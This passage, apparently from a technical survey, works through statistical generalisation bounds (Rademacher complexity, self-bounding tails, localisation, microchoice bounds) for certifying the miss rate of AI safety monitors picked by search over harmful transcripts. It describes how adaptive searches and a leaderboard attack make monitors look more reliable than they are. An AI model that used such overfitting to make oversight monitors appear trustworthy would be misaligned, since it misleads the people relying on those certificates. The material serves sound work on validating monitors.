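The Rademacher bound is much looser than the union bound here because Massart's lemma uses the number of candidates and the length of their vectors, but ignores how much their mistakes overlap, which was the reason for measuring complexity in the first place. Without that information, the proof is a longer way of counting candidates, and it loses tightness at two steps. First, symmetrisation doubles the 4.8 points, whereas applying the same exponential argument directly to the gaps between true and observed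 error would limit the average of G to 4.8 points. Second, the proof adds 2.7 points for confidence, while the union bound combines the two amounts under one square root, √(4.8² + 2.7²), which is about 5.5.

### Near-copies and thresholds

The measure gives a lower limit when the candidates resemble each other. Suppose all the candidates are rewordings of one base prompt, and each disagrees with the base monitor on at most 10 of the 2,000 transcripts. A rewording's sum then differs from the base monitor's sum by at most 10. The base monitor's sum averages zero, so R̂ is at most 10/2,000, or 0.5 percentage points, whether there are ten thousand rewordings or ten million. If the developer knew that this held for any sample, the expected form would give a limit of 1% + 1% + 2.7% = 4.7%. That is lower than the 6.5% from counting with Hoeffding's inequality, but about twice the exact limit.

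Thresholds on a single score are a clear example of near-copies. Suppose one monitor scores every transcript and the developer tries 10,000 thresholds, presumably with a cap on false alarms that stops them from lowering the threshold until the monitor flags everything. Each threshold misses the k lowest-scoring harmful transcripts, for some k from 0 to 2,000. The 10,000 thresholds therefore produce at most 2,001 different patterns of misses, and neighbouring patterns differ by one transcript.

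Adding up the random signs from the lowest-scoring transcript upwards gives a random walk that moves one step up or down at each transcript. The largest sum is the highest point the walk reaches, which averages about 35 for 2,000 steps. R̂ for this class is therefore about 35/2,000, or 1.8 percentage points, even with infinitely many thresholds.

The older Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a stronger result. It applies because the miss rate at a given threshold is the share of harmful transcripts that score below it. In its one-sided form, for δ up to 1/2, the inequality implies that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss rate exceeds the observed rate by at most √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) at all thresholds simultaneously. This margin is 2.7 points, the same as Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single threshold fixed in advance.

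| Method, for 10,000 thresholds on one score | Points added to the observed miss rate |
|---|---|
| Massart's lemma with 10,000 candidates | 12.3 |
| Massart's lemma with 2,001 patterns | 11.5 |
| Complexity from the random walk | 6.3 |
| Union bound with Hoeffding's inequality | 5.5 |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality | 2.7 |

For a winner with 20 misses, the last row gives a limit of 3.7%. The exact binomial limit with a count of 10,000 is lower, at 2.37%, and would stay lower until the developer had tried more than a trillion thresholds. Like Hoeffding's inequality, the threshold inequality allows for error rates near 50%, so it gives a lower limit than the exact binomial calculation only when the observed miss rate is above roughly 6%. It is useful in practice because the developer doesn't have to fix a list of thresholds before seeing the scores. It can also be combined with the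 union bound, so a developer with 10,000 monitors can give each one a share δ/10,000 of the risk, and the limit of 6.5% then covers every threshold on every monitor.

### Classes with infinitely many members

Many searches adjust numerical weights rather than choosing from a list. The simplest activation probe multiplies each number in a model's internal state by a weight and adds up the results. If the state has more than 2,000 dimensions, some choice of weights can typically produce any pattern of misses on 2,000 transcripts. The complexity of the errors is then 1/2, so the bound is vacuous.

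Limiting the size of the weights makes a bound possible. Suppose the weight vector has length at most B and every input vector has length at most r. The weights that best match the random signs point along the signed sum of the inputs, Σ σᵢxᵢ. The average squared length of this sum is at most nr², because the products of different inputs average to zero once the random signs are included. Bandeira and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the probe's scores is at most Br/√n, however many dimensions the state has.

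To get from scores to errors, they replace the error count with a stricter one. A score on the wrong side of zero counts as a full error, and a score on the right side counts as a partial error if it lies within a margin γ of zero. This partial count changes by at most 1/γ per unit of score, and a result known as Talagrand's contraction lemma shows that it multiplies the complexity by no more than that. The textbook form then becomes

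true error ≤ average partial error count + 2Br / (γ√n) + 3 · √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

With 2,000 transcripts, the middle term is 4.5 percentage points if the margin equals the largest possible score, Br. It rises to 45 points if the margin is a tenth of Br, and the bound is vacuous if the margin is below about 1/22 of Br. So the theorem covers infinitely many probes, but it gives a useful limit only if almost all harmful transcripts score far from the boundary, on the correct side.

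Weighted averages of existing monitors form another infinite class. Bartlett and Mendelson show that adding every weighted average of a set of scoring rules does not increase the complexity of the scores. For any sign pattern, the signed sum for a weighted average is the weighted average of the individual rules' signed sums, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Turning the averaged score into a yes-or-no decision again requires a margin.

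### Estimating the complexity by flipping labels

The bound from Massart's lemma can be far too high, and few classes have a structure as simple as thresholds. The developer can instead estimate R̂ by simulation, which means drawing a random sign pattern, finding the largest sum that any candidate achieves, repeating this for other patterns and averaging the results. Pellegrina calls this the Monte Carlo empirical Rademacher average.

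Bartlett and colleagues point out that each draw is an ordinary search on scrambled labels. In the running example, the developer relabels the harmful transcripts marked + as harmless and leaves the others alone. A candidate then disagrees with the new labels on

(number of plus signs) − Σ σᵢ · e(h, i)

transcripts, so the candidate with the fewest disagreements is the one with the largest sum. The same program that looks for the best monitor can therefore look for the best fit to noise.

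Estimating R̂ takes little computation when the pool is a fixed list. The developer has already run all 10,000 monitors on all 2,000 transcripts, so each draw only adds and subtracts entries in the stored table of results. For the pool of mediocre monitors, which miss about 40 transcripts each and err independently, the largest sum in each draw would average about 25. R̂ would then be about 1.2 percentage points, a quarter of the upper bound from Massart's lemma.

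If the search trains probes or writes new prompts, there is no complete table to reuse. The candidate that best fits one set of scrambled labels may never have appeared in the real search, so every draw needs its own full search. If one search takes a day, 100 draws would take 100 days. Bartlett and Mendelson warn that the optimisation is hard for most classes of practical interest, and they developed their rules for combining simpler classes partly to avoid it.

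Few draws are necessary, because McDiarmid's inequality also applies to the coin tosses. If the developer first subtracts 1/2 from every error value, Pellegrina's bound for k draws allows for an error of √(ln(1/δ) / 2kn) in the estimate of R̂. At 95% confidence, that is 2.7 points for one draw and 0.27 points for 100. One draw can even be enough to limit R directly. Pellegrina does this by treating each transcript and its sign as one data point. The limit includes a margin of 2.7 points, which is no more than the same inequality requires for getting from an exactly known R̂ to R.

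Bartlett and colleagues also use a version with no random signs. They flip the labels of the first half of the sample and search once to find the candidate whose error rates on the two halves differ most. This difference, called the maximum discrepancy, replaces 2R̂ in the bound.

All these estimates depend on finding the best fit to the noise. A search that stops early finds a smaller sum than the true maximum, so the estimated complexity is too low and the resulting limit may be invalid. For example, a search on scrambled labels that covered only 100 of the 10,000 mediocre monitors would find a largest sum of about 16 instead of 25. The estimated complexity would be 0.8 points instead of 1.2, and the limit would be almost a point too low. Stopping the search for the monitor itself early does not invalidate the limit, because the bound holds for every candidate in the pool.

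Bartlett and colleagues note one exception, which is when the program always searches the same subset of the class. The estimate is then valid for that subset, which also contains the winner. This would cover a fixed shortlist of prompts. It is much less clear that it covers a program that revises prompts in response to their scores, because scrambled labels could lead the program to different prompts than the real labels would. A language model asked to write monitors might never propose the odd rules that fit random labels best, so its failure to find them would not show that the class lacks them.

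### The price of confidence

The last term of the textbook form, 3 · √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), remains even if the complexity is estimated perfectly. It does not depend on the candidates, and with 2,000 transcripts and 95% confidence it is 9.1 percentage points. For a single monitor fixed in advance, whose complexity is zero, 20 misses would give a limit of 10.1%, compared with 1.45% from the binomial distribution. For the mediocre pool, the complexity adds 2.5 points, less than a third of what this term adds.

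Replacing one transcript changes G − 2R̂ by at most 3/n, so a single use of McDiarmid's inequality on this difference avoids dividing δ and lowers the term slightly, to 8.2 points. Bartlett and Mendelson's bound for the maximum discrepancy has the same term. In their more general theorem, which also covers graded losses, the term is 12.1 points.

Collecting more data reduces the term slowly, because it shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Getting it down to one percentage point takes about 166,000 harmful transcripts, and a tenth of a point takes 16.6 million. These numbers are so large because McDiarmid's inequality allows for every transcript to shift the result by the full 1/n. When monitors miss only a few transcripts in a hundred, most transcripts have much less influence than that, and Pellegrina uses self-bounding functions to exploit this.

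The complexity is also too coarse for accurate monitors. It takes the maximum over the whole pool, including candidates with so many misses that no developer would choose them, and these have the most freedom to match random signs. Koltchinskii and Panchenko point out that a complexity computed this way cannot recover the faster convergence possible when the winner makes no errors.

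## Self-bounding concentration and candidates with few errors

Concentration inequalities for self-bounding functions reduce the large margin for confidence that McDiarmid's inequality requires, and they reduce it most when errors are rare.

### Two conditions

Let Z be a quantity computed from n independent data points, and let Zᵢ be a version of it computed without the i-th point. Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (2009), in *On concentration of self-bounding functions*, call Z self-bounding if every possible sample satisfies

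0 ≤ Z − Zᵢ ≤ 1 for every i, and Σ (Z − Zᵢ) ≤ Z.

Removing one data point may lower Z by at most 1 and may never raise it, and the drops for all n points may add up to no more than Z itself. A small value of Z therefore means that Z is not very sensitive to the data. (Self-bounding learning algorithms, which output a classifier together with an error bound, are a different idea with a similar name.)

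The number of transcripts that one fixed monitor misses is the simplest example of a self-bounding quantity. Removing a missed transcript lowers the count by 1, and removing a caught one leaves it unchanged, so the drops add up to exactly the count. For a monitor that misses 20 of 2,000 transcripts, the drops total 20, whereas McDiarmid's inequality would allow for a change of 1 at each of the 2,000.

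The winner's number of misses, Z, is not self-bounding, because removing a transcript can change which candidate wins. Suppose each of 2,000 candidates misses exactly one transcript, and no two miss the same one. The winner then has one miss. Removing any one of those transcripts leaves some candidate with no misses, so the drops total 2,000 although Z is only 1. *Concentration Inequalities Using the Entropy Method* (Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart, 2003) proves a separate inequality for the lowest observed error in a class, with an extra term for the largest gap between true and observed error. It implies that a low winning score varies little from sample to sample if the class is not too large. This does not limit the optimism, because a stable score can still be below the winner's true error.

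### Why the empirical complexity qualifies

Let Z be n · R̂, the average over all sign patterns σ of the largest sum Σ σᵢ · e(h, i) among the candidates h. Let Zᵢ be the same average with transcript i left out.

For a fixed sign pattern, let h* be the candidate with the largest sum. Leaving out transcript i lowers the sum of h* by σᵢ · e(h*, i). Since h* is still a candidate, the largest sum drops by at most this amount, which is at most 1. Adding up these bounds over all transcripts gives Σ σᵢ · e(h*, i), which is the largest sum itself. Averaging over the sign patterns gives Z − Zᵢ ≤ 1 and Σ (Z − Zᵢ) ≤ Z.

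It remains to show that Z is never below Zᵢ. For any fixed signs of the other transcripts, let h be the candidate with the largest sum when transcript i is left out. Putting transcript i back changes the sum of h by +e(h, i) or −e(h, i) with equal probability, so the sum of h stays the same on average. The new largest sum is at least the sum of h, so on average it is no smaller than the largest sum without transcript i.

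The 2003 paper by Boucheron and colleagues gives this proof in a more general form, for vectors of length at most 1. For monitors, the proof requires error values between −1 and 1 and a pool fixed before anyone sees the transcripts. The tail bounds below also require independent transcripts. The number of candidates and the overlap between their errors do not matter.

### From the variance to the tail

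The Efron–Stein inequality limits the variance of any function of independent data points:

Var(Z) ≤ ½ · average of Σ (Z − Z⁽ⁱ⁾)²,

where Z⁽ⁱ⁾ is the value after a new draw replaces the i-th data point. If the other points stay fixed, half the average squared difference between two independent draws is simply the variance of Z. That variance is at most the average squared distance from any number that does not depend on the i-th point, such as Zᵢ. For a self-bounding function, this gives

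Var(Z) ≤ average of Σ (Z − Zᵢ)² ≤ average of Σ (Z − Zᵢ) ≤ average of Z.

The middle step works because each drop is between 0 and 1, so squaring cannot increase it.

Suppose the expected complexity R is 2 percentage points and there are 2,000 transcripts. Then n · R̂ has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of at most √40, or 6.3, so the standard deviation of R̂ is at most 0.32 points. If the developer knew only that each transcript could change n · R̂ by up to 1, the standard deviation of n · R̂ could be as high as √(2,000/4), or 22.4, which is 1.1 points for R̂.

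A certificate needs a limit on the probability of a large deviation, and the variance alone gives only a weak one. Writing μ for the average of Z, Boucheron and colleagues give these tails for any self-bounding function:

P( Z ≤ μ − t ) ≤ e^( −t² / 2μ ), for t between 0 and μ,

P( Z ≥ μ + t ) ≤ e^( −t² / (2μ + 2t/3) ), for any t > 0.

They resemble the tails of a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events and has a variance equal to its mean.

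The proof uses the entropy method, which, like the proof of Massart's lemma, works with averages of exponentials. Let H(λ) be the logarithm of the average of e^(λ(Z − μ)). For every λ > 0, Markov's inequality implies that P(Z ≥ μ + t) is at most e^(H(λ) − λt), so an upper bound on H gives a bound on the tail. The method starts from a modified logarithmic Sobolev inequality, which limits the entropy of e^(λZ), a measure of how unevenly its values are spread, by a sum with one term for each data point:

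average of [ λZ · e^(λZ) ] − (average of e^(λZ)) · ln(average of e^(λZ)) ≤ Σ average of [ e^(λZ) · ψ(−λ(Z − Zᵢ)) ],

where ψ(x) = eˣ − x − 1. Because ψ is convex, ψ(0) is zero and each drop lies between 0 and 1, each factor ψ(−λ(Z − Zᵢ)) is at most (Z − Zᵢ) · ψ(−λ). The drops add up to at most Z, so Z can replace their sum. Dividing by the average of e^(λZ) leaves a differential inequality for H:

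(1 − e^(−λ)) · H′(λ) − H(λ) ≤ μ · ψ(−λ).

Solving it gives H(λ) ≤ μ · (e^λ − λ − 1). The right-hand side is the value of H for a Poisson distribution with mean μ. Negative values of λ give the lower tail in the same way, and choosing the best λ for each t completes the proof.

### Inverting the tail

The developer knows R̂ and wants an upper limit on R, so the lower tail is the relevant one. With L = ln(1/δ), it implies that with probability at least 1 − δ,

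nR − √(2L · nR) ≤ nR̂.

This is a quadratic inequality in √(nR). Solving it gives the form that Pellegrina uses:

R ≤ R̂ + L/n + √( (L/n)² + 2L · R̂/n ).

If R̂ is 2 points, n is 2,000 and δ is 0.025 (half of the total risk of 5%), the formula adds 1.1 points to R̂, while McDiarmid's inequality adds 3.0. If R̂ were zero, the formula would add 0.37 points, while McDiarmid's inequality would still add 3.0.

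*Local Rademacher Complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2005) tightens the tail by subtracting 1/2 from every error value, which leaves R̂ unchanged. Every value is then +1/2 or −1/2, so 2n · R̂ is also self-bounding. This replaces L with L/2 in the formula and reduces the margin from 1.1 to 0.7 points.

The same inversion applies to a monitor's number of misses. With 10,000 candidates, the union bound requires L = ln(N/δ), which is 12.2 at 95% confidence. For a winner with 20 misses in 2,000, the result is

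1% + 0.61% + √( 0.61%² + 2 × 0.61% × 1% ) ≈ 2.9%.

This is better than the 3.3% from Langford's approximation and worse than the exact 2.37%. Using the full Poisson tail instead of the simplified exponent lowers it to about 2.5%. The self-bounding tail therefore offers no advantage over the binomial distribution for counts, but it is useful for R̂, because nobody can write down the exact distribution of R̂ for a real pool.

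### Fewer random sign patterns

The same approach tightens the bound on the error in a simulated estimate of R̂. McDiarmid's inequality allowed an error of 2.7 points with one sign pattern and 0.27 with 100. Pellegrina treats the simulated average as a function of the random signs and shows that it satisfies a weaker version of the self-bounding conditions, in which the squared drops add up to at most a multiple of the function's value plus a constant. For yes-or-no errors, the constant depends on the largest share of transcripts that any candidate misses.

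In the pool of 10,000 mediocre monitors, each with a true miss rate of 2%, the worst would typically miss about 66 transcripts, or 3.3%. Pellegrina's bound then allows for an error of about 2.0 points with one sign pattern and 0.17 with 100. He also bounds the expected complexity R directly from one simulated pattern. If the developer knew that no true miss rate in the pool exceeded 2%, the margin from this second bound would be about 1.5 points, compared with 2.7 from McDiarmid's inequality. The smaller margin is worthwhile when each sign pattern requires a new search.

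### The largest gap needs its own inequality

The self-bounding tail replaces only part of the margin in the textbook bound. The textbook bound also requires an upper limit on G, the largest gap between true and observed error in the pool, and McDiarmid's inequality adds 3.0 points for this step no matter how few errors the candidates make.

Talagrand proved an inequality for such maxima that depends on the variance of the candidates' errors, and Bousquet later improved its constants. Let A be the average of G over samples, and let v be the largest variance of any candidate's error on a single transcript. For a candidate with true miss rate p, this variance is p(1 − p). In the form that Bartlett and colleagues use, Bousquet's result implies that with probability at least 1 − δ,

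G ≤ A + √( 2L · (v + 2A) / n ) + L/(3n).

As before, symmetrisation shows that A is at most 2R. For the mediocre monitors, v is 0.0196 and R̂ is about 1.25 points. Splitting the 5% risk equally between R̂ and G gives these limits for a winner with 20 misses:

| Inequality used for R̂ | Inequality used for G | Limit on the winner's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| McDiarmid | McDiarmid | 12.6% |
| Self-bounding tail | McDiarmid | 7.7% |
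| Self-bounding tail | Bousquet | 6.6% |

The two improvements nearly halve the limit, but only to the 6.5% that Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound already give. Most of the remaining limit comes from the complexity, which enters both through A and under the square root.

Bousquet's inequality also requires a limit on v, which depends on the worst candidate in the pool. If a single early draft misses half the transcripts, v is 1/4 and the square root is at least as large as McDiarmid's margin, so Bousquet's inequality loses its advantage. Bartlett and colleagues warn that the inequality is not useful for a whole class when the only known limit on the variance is the trivial one.

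If the pool contains no bad candidates, the developer can show this from the data. The candidate with the highest true miss rate doesn't depend on which transcripts are sampled, so the ordinary binomial limit applies to it without any correction for searching, even though nobody knows which candidate it is. Its miss count is at most the highest in the pool, so a highest count of 66 gives a 95% limit of about 4.0% on its true miss rate, and therefore on every candidate's. Pellegrina obtains a similar limit by showing that the highest count is self-bounding.

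This limit of 4.0% also applies to the winner and is lower than all three limits in the table. It holds for any number of candidates, even infinitely many. But the limit rises with the miss rate of the worst candidate, and a search that starts from poor monitors and improves them will usually leave some with high miss rates in the pool.

When every candidate has low variance, complexity bounds for the whole pool can also shrink faster than 1/√n. Pellegrina credits Oneto and colleagues with showing this in 2016, and suggests that his estimates of the largest average squared error could be useful for such "global" fast rates.

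### A self-bounding result in the wrong direction

Could the self-bounding tail limit G as well? Pellegrina proves that n · G satisfies a relaxed form of the conditions, in which the drops may add up to at most n · G + nγ. The constant γ is 1 minus the lowest true error in the pool. With probability at least 1 − δ,

G ≤ A + √( (L/3n)² + 2L · (A + γ)/n ) + L/(3n).

For a pool with even one accurate monitor, γ is close to 1. Pellegrina adds an imaginary candidate without errors to every pool, which makes γ exactly 1. For the mediocre monitors, the bound adds about 6.2 points to A, compared with 3.0 from McDiarmid's inequality and 1.9 from Bousquet's. It would add less than McDiarmid's only if A + γ were below roughly 1/4, which would require every candidate to miss more than three quarters of the harmful transcripts.

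The reason is that the proof measures sensitivity by replacing each transcript with the one that lowers the gap most. The gap is a candidate's true error minus its observed error, so replacing a transcript that the monitor caught with one that it misses lowers n · G by up to 1. An accurate monitor catches almost all transcripts, so almost all of them contribute to the total. The bound is then about twice as large as McDiarmid's because it allows a variance of up to 1 for each transcript, whereas a quantity that varies within an interval of length 1 has a variance of at most 1/4.

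The bound works well in the opposite direction, where observed error exceeds true error. Only replacing a missed transcript with a caught one lowers that gap, and missed transcripts are rare. The constant becomes the highest true error in the pool, 2% for the mediocre monitors, and the margin is about 1.5 points, less than Bousquet's 1.9. But a certificate has to limit how far observed error can fall below true error, and this bound only limits how far it can rise above it. Counting catches instead of misses does not help, because it swaps both the direction and the constant. Pellegrina notes that his bound can improve on McDiarmid's in only one direction at a time, because the two constants cannot both be small.

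### Restricting attention to good candidates

If one poor monitor can spoil the bound for the whole pool, a natural remedy is to leave the poor monitors out. Localisation does this by measuring complexity only among candidates with low error. But the true errors are unknown, and a developer needs a bound to tell which candidates have low error.

Koltchinskii and Panchenko get around this iteratively, as Bartlett and colleagues describe. They start with the complexity of the whole class, which gives a first upper bound on the selected classifier's true error. They then recompute the complexity using only candidates whose observed error is at most twice that bound, obtain a smaller bound, and repeat.

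Massart's lemma shows why this helps. A candidate that misses at most a share r of the n transcripts has an error vector of length at most √(rn), so the complexity of all such candidates is at most

√( 2r · ln N / n ).

In the running example, this is 9.6 points at r = 1. Ignoring constants and the margin for confidence, the developer can insert 9.6% as the new value of r and get 3.0 points. Further rounds give 1.7, 1.2 and 1.1. The sequence approaches the fixed point, the value of r at which the complexity of the candidates with error up to r equals r itself:

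r* = 2 ln N / n, or about 0.92%.

The complexity of the whole pool shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of transcripts, but the fixed point shrinks as 1/n. Quadrupling n therefore halves the complexity and divides the fixed point by four.

Koltchinskii and Panchenko's method requires a class that contains a candidate with a true error of zero. Bartlett and colleagues prove a bound without this assumption. They choose a number K > 1 in advance and show that with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

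true error ≤ K/(K − 1) · observed error + 6K · r* + (11 + 5K) · L/n.

Here r* is the fixed point of the expected complexity for a slightly larger pool that also contains each candidate's errors multiplied by every factor between 0 and 1.

The proof rescales the poor candidates instead of removing them. Pick a level r. Leave the errors of a candidate with true error p ≤ r as they are, and multiply those of every other candidate by r/p. All the variances are now at most r, so Bousquet's inequality gives a good limit on V, the largest gap between the true and observed averages of the rescaled errors. Suppose this limit shows that V ≤ r/K. For a candidate with p ≤ r and observed error q, it follows directly that p ≤ q + r/K. For a candidate with p > r,

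(r/p) · (p − q) ≤ r/K, so p − q ≤ p/K, and hence p ≤ K/(K − 1) · q.

So in either case p is at most K/(K − 1) · q + r/K. We still have to find an r for which V ≤ r/K. The main terms in the bound on V grow only as √r, while r/K grows in proportion to r, so a large enough r always works. An r of order K² · r*, plus a confidence term, is enough, and dividing it by K gives the terms in the theorem.

### What localisation costs

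For 10,000 candidates, applying the exponential argument behind Massart's lemma to the random transcripts as well as the signs shows that r* is at most 2.14 · ln N / n. With 2,000 transcripts, this is about 1.0%, slightly above the rough figure of 0.92%. With K = 1.4 and 20 misses, the limit is then

3.5% + 8.3% + 2.7% ≈ 14.5%.

This is worse than the 13.3% from Massart's lemma without localisation. The faster rate becomes an advantage only in larger samples. In the following table, the winner always misses 1% of the transcripts, and K has the best value for that miss rate and sample size:

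| Harmful transcripts | Whole pool, Massart's lemma | Localised bound | Counting, self-bounding tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.3% | 14.5% | 2.9% |
| 20,000 | 4.9% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| 200,000 | 2.2% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

At 20,000 transcripts, localisation gives a tighter bound than the complexity of the whole pool, but counting is tighter than localisation throughout. The localised bound's excess over 1% also shrinks more slowly than 1/n. To bring K/(K − 1) close to 1, the developer must choose a large K, which multiplies the other terms. The best compromise leaves an excess of roughly √(q · r*), where q is the winner's miss rate, so the excess shrinks at the full 1/n rate only when q is close to zero. Counting with the exact or the self-bounding tail has the same limitation, but with much smaller constants.

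Bartlett and colleagues also prove a version that divides the class into slices with similar variances, but it has larger constants, 704 and 26 instead of 6 and 5. With 2,000 transcripts and K = 1.4, that version gives a limit of about 980%.

Both versions use the expected complexity, which depends on the unknown distribution. For a fixed list of candidates, the developer can bound it by a calculation like the one above, but for most classes they would have to estimate it from the data. Bartlett and colleagues provide a fixed point based on the empirical complexity, calculated from candidates with low observed error. For a fixed list, the developer only has to ignore the rows of the results table with many misses. For a trained class, they have to search, for each pattern of random signs, for a classifier that fits the signs and has low observed error. Bartlett and colleagues reduce this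 to a search with weighted errors.

The empirical version is too loose for the running example. It multiplies the complexity by 20 and adds 13 · ln(3/δ)/n before finding the fixed point. With 2,000 transcripts and K = 1.4, the added term alone raises the limit by about 22 points, even for a pool of one candidate. The paper also shows that, under mild conditions, the empirical fixed point is probably within a constant factor of the true one, but this factor can be 3,969. The paper makes no attempt to optimise it.

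A developer would most want a localised bound for classes whose candidates nobody can count. For a class with VC dimension d, Bartlett and colleagues obtain a limit in which the excess is proportional to d · ln(n/d)/n, the best rate known at the time. Because they don't specify the constant of proportionality, the theorem describes how the limit shrinks with more data but doesn't give a number that a developer could put on a certificate.

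## Search in steps and candidates proposed after seeing scores

The bounds so far require the pool of candidates to be fixed before anyone sees the transcripts. In an adaptive search, later candidates depend on earlier scores, so the sample influences which candidates are proposed. The developer then has to work out which candidates to count.

### Why the scored candidates are too few

For example, a greedy search might run for five rounds. In each round, the program makes ten variations of the current monitor, scores them on the 2,000 harmful transcripts and keeps the one with the fewest misses as the starting point for the next round. It scores 50 candidates, but a different sample could have led it to keep a different variation in any round, so it could have ended at any of 10⁵ = 100,000 monitors.

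The union bound needs a list that does not depend on the sample. The 100,000 possible endpoints form such a list, but the 50 scored candidates do not, because the sample determined which variations the program made after the first round. For a winner with 20 misses, the exact binomial limit is 2.55% with a count of 100,000. A count of 50 would give a limit of 1.89%, but that limit would not be guaranteed.

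That gap is small, but counting only the scored candidates can cause a large error. In a well-known attack on competition leaderboards, the developer scores 1,000 worthless monitors, which flag transcripts by arbitrary, unrelated rules and all have a true miss rate of 50%. The developer then reverses every monitor that missed more than half of the sample and takes a majority vote of all 1,000. After the reversals, each monitor is right on this sample about 0.9 percentage points more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. It misses only about 29% of the sample but still misses 50% of new transcripts.

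The optimism is therefore about 21 points. Hoeffding's inequality with a count of 1,001 scored candidates gives a margin of only 5.0 points. But the developer could have reversed any subset of the monitors, so there were 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible votes. Counting all of them gives a valid margin of 42 points, which is too wide to be useful.

### Adding up the options along the path

Freund (2000), in *Self bounding learning algorithms*, proposed algorithms that output an error bound along with the classifier, because bounds calculated before seeing any data are usually far too pessimistic. The microchoice bound is the simplest version to calculate. Langford and Blum (2003), in *Microchoice Bounds and Self Bounding Learning Algorithms*, designed it for algorithms that make a sequence of small choices.

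They picture the search as a tree. The root holds the whole risk δ and divides it equally among the options in the first round. Each option divides its share equally among the options that would follow it, and so on down to the final candidates. A candidate reached through option sets of sizes C₁, C₂, …, C_d therefore receives a share of δ / (C₁ · C₂ · … · C_d). This is the Occam's razor bound with weights that come from the search itself. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate in the tree satisfies

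true error ≤ observed error + √( ( ln(1/δ) + ln C₁ + … + ln C_d ) / 2n ).

In the five-round search, the logarithms add up to 5 · ln 10, or 11.5. Adding ln 20 for 95% confidence gives 14.5, so the margin is √(14.5 / 4,000), or 6.0 points, and the limit is 7.0%. The exact binomial version gives 2.55%. Counting 100,000 candidates gives the same two results, because every path offers the same number of options.

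The bound improves on counting when some paths offer fewer options than others. Suppose the program discards variations that break a formatting rule, and the path it took offered 10, 4, 3, 2 and 2 options. The product is 480, and the exact limit falls to 2.11%, however many options the other paths would have offered. The program only has to record how many options it had at each step.

A monitor might flag any transcript that contains at least one of a set of chosen words. Langford and Blum analyse a greedy program that builds this kind of rule by adding one feature at a time until it stops. With 1,000 possible words, choosing five and then stopping takes six choices, each from at most 1,001 options. If the monitor misses none of the 2,000 transcripts, counting the options at each of these steps gives a limit of about 2.2%, while counting all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of words gives about 30%.

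The main weakness is that the bound treats each order of choosing the same words as a separate candidate, so one set of five words counts as 120 candidates. Merging successive steps can remove some of this duplication, but the program then has to compute which paths lead to the same endpoint.

### What the proposer is allowed to see

The tree has to be fixed before the data, so that the transcripts can influence the options in each round only through the earlier choices. If a language model writes the ten variations, the developer can meet this condition by fixing the model, its instructions and its random seeds in advance, and showing it only the monitor that won the previous round.

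Automated searches often give the model more information than that. Each message that the model could have received might have led it to different variations, so each one needs its own branch. The following table counts these branches for the five-round search, with a winner that misses 20 transcripts:

| What the model learns after each of the first four rounds | Logarithm of the number of paths | Points added by Hoeffding's inequality | Exact limit |
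|---|---|---|---|
| Which variation won | 11.5 | 6.0 | 2.55% |
| The order of all ten | 62.7 | 12.8 | 5.8% |
| The number of misses for all ten | 306.4 | 27.8 | 17.6% |

All three searches score 50 candidates, but their limits differ because more detailed feedback gives the model more ways to fit its proposals to the sample. If the model also reads the missed transcripts, this way of counting no longer gives a useful limit, because there are far too many possible messages.

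### Ruling out paths the search would not have taken

The microchoice bound counts every option, including those that had no real chance of being chosen. Freund's method is meant to exclude such options. His example is C4.5, a program that builds decision trees by repeatedly choosing the best way to split the data. If one split is far better than the rest at every step, another sample would almost certainly lead to the same tree, so only that tree needs to be counted.

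Freund assumes that the program sees the data only through statistical queries, which ask what share of the sample has some property, such as being missed by a given monitor. He then considers every run that could occur if each answer were within α of the true share for the whole distribution. Together these runs form the query tree. If the tree contains Q different queries and ends in H different classifiers, the chance that the winner's true error exceeds its observed error by more than ε is at most

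2Q · e^(−2nα²) + H · e^(−2nε²).

The first term bounds the probability that some answer is off by more than α, in which case the search could leave the tree. The second term is the union bound over the classifiers in the tree.

Nobody can draw this tree exactly, because the true shares are unknown. Freund follows every answer within 2α of the observed one. If the observed answers are within α of the truth, this larger tree contains the true one. The program starts with a high estimate of Q, builds the tree, counts the queries in it and repeats the calculation with the lower count until the result stops changing. Freund proves that the final limit is valid for any distribution, and that in the worst case it is no looser than the limit obtained by counting every classifier and using δ/2 as the risk.

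The five-round search has 111,110 possible queries, one for each monitor that could appear in any round. Giving half of δ to the queries makes α about 6.3 points. The program can rule out a variation only if its observed miss rate is more than 4α, or 25 points, above the winner's. If all nine losing variations are that far behind in each of the first four rounds, only the ten variations in the last round remain, and the exact limit is 1.80%. If they are also that far behind in the last round, a single classifier remains and the limit is 1.54%.

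A 25-point lead is possible when the first drafts are poor, but not among monitors that all miss only a few transcripts in a hundred. The required lead is so large partly because the method uses Hoeffding's inequality for the queries. Exact binomial limits would separate accurate monitors at much smaller differences.

Building the tree can also take exponentially longer than the original search, because the tree usually branches at many queries. For local search, which repeatedly moves to a better neighbouring classifier, Freund gives a faster method that tracks only two sets: the classifiers that the search would reach whichever answers it received within the tolerance, and all those it might reach. The resulting limit is looser, but in his example of a search over many numerical parameters with one clearly best path, it still reduces the margin by a factor of roughly the square root of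 the number of parameters. He could not say in general when such gains would occur, and called for experiments to find out.

Langford and Blum combine the two approaches in the adaptive microchoice bound. At each step, the program assigns part of the remaining risk to the accuracy of its queries and divides the rest among the options that it cannot rule out. It does this only along the path it takes, so it avoids building the tree. The sum of logarithms then counts only the remaining options, but has an extra term of ln(d + 1) for a path with d steps.

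| Treatment of the five-round search | Exact limit with 20 misses |
|---|---|
| Microchoice bound | 2.55% |
| Adaptive microchoice, no option ruled out | 2.69% |
| Adaptive microchoice, every losing option ruled out | 1.67% |
| Freund's method, every losing option ruled out | 1.54% |

The adaptive bound therefore loses little when it rules nothing out. It also needs smaller leads than Freund's method, about 16 to 19 points, because it does not have to allow for queries on paths the program never took. Leads this large would still be unusual in the last rounds of a search for a good monitor.

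### Monitors written as prompts

A developer can avoid tracking the search by assigning a weight to every possible prompt. The Occam's razor bound then holds for all prompts at once. The developer can use any feedback, including the full text of the missed transcripts, because the bound covers whatever prompt the search produces. The language model that receives the prompt must be fixed in advance.

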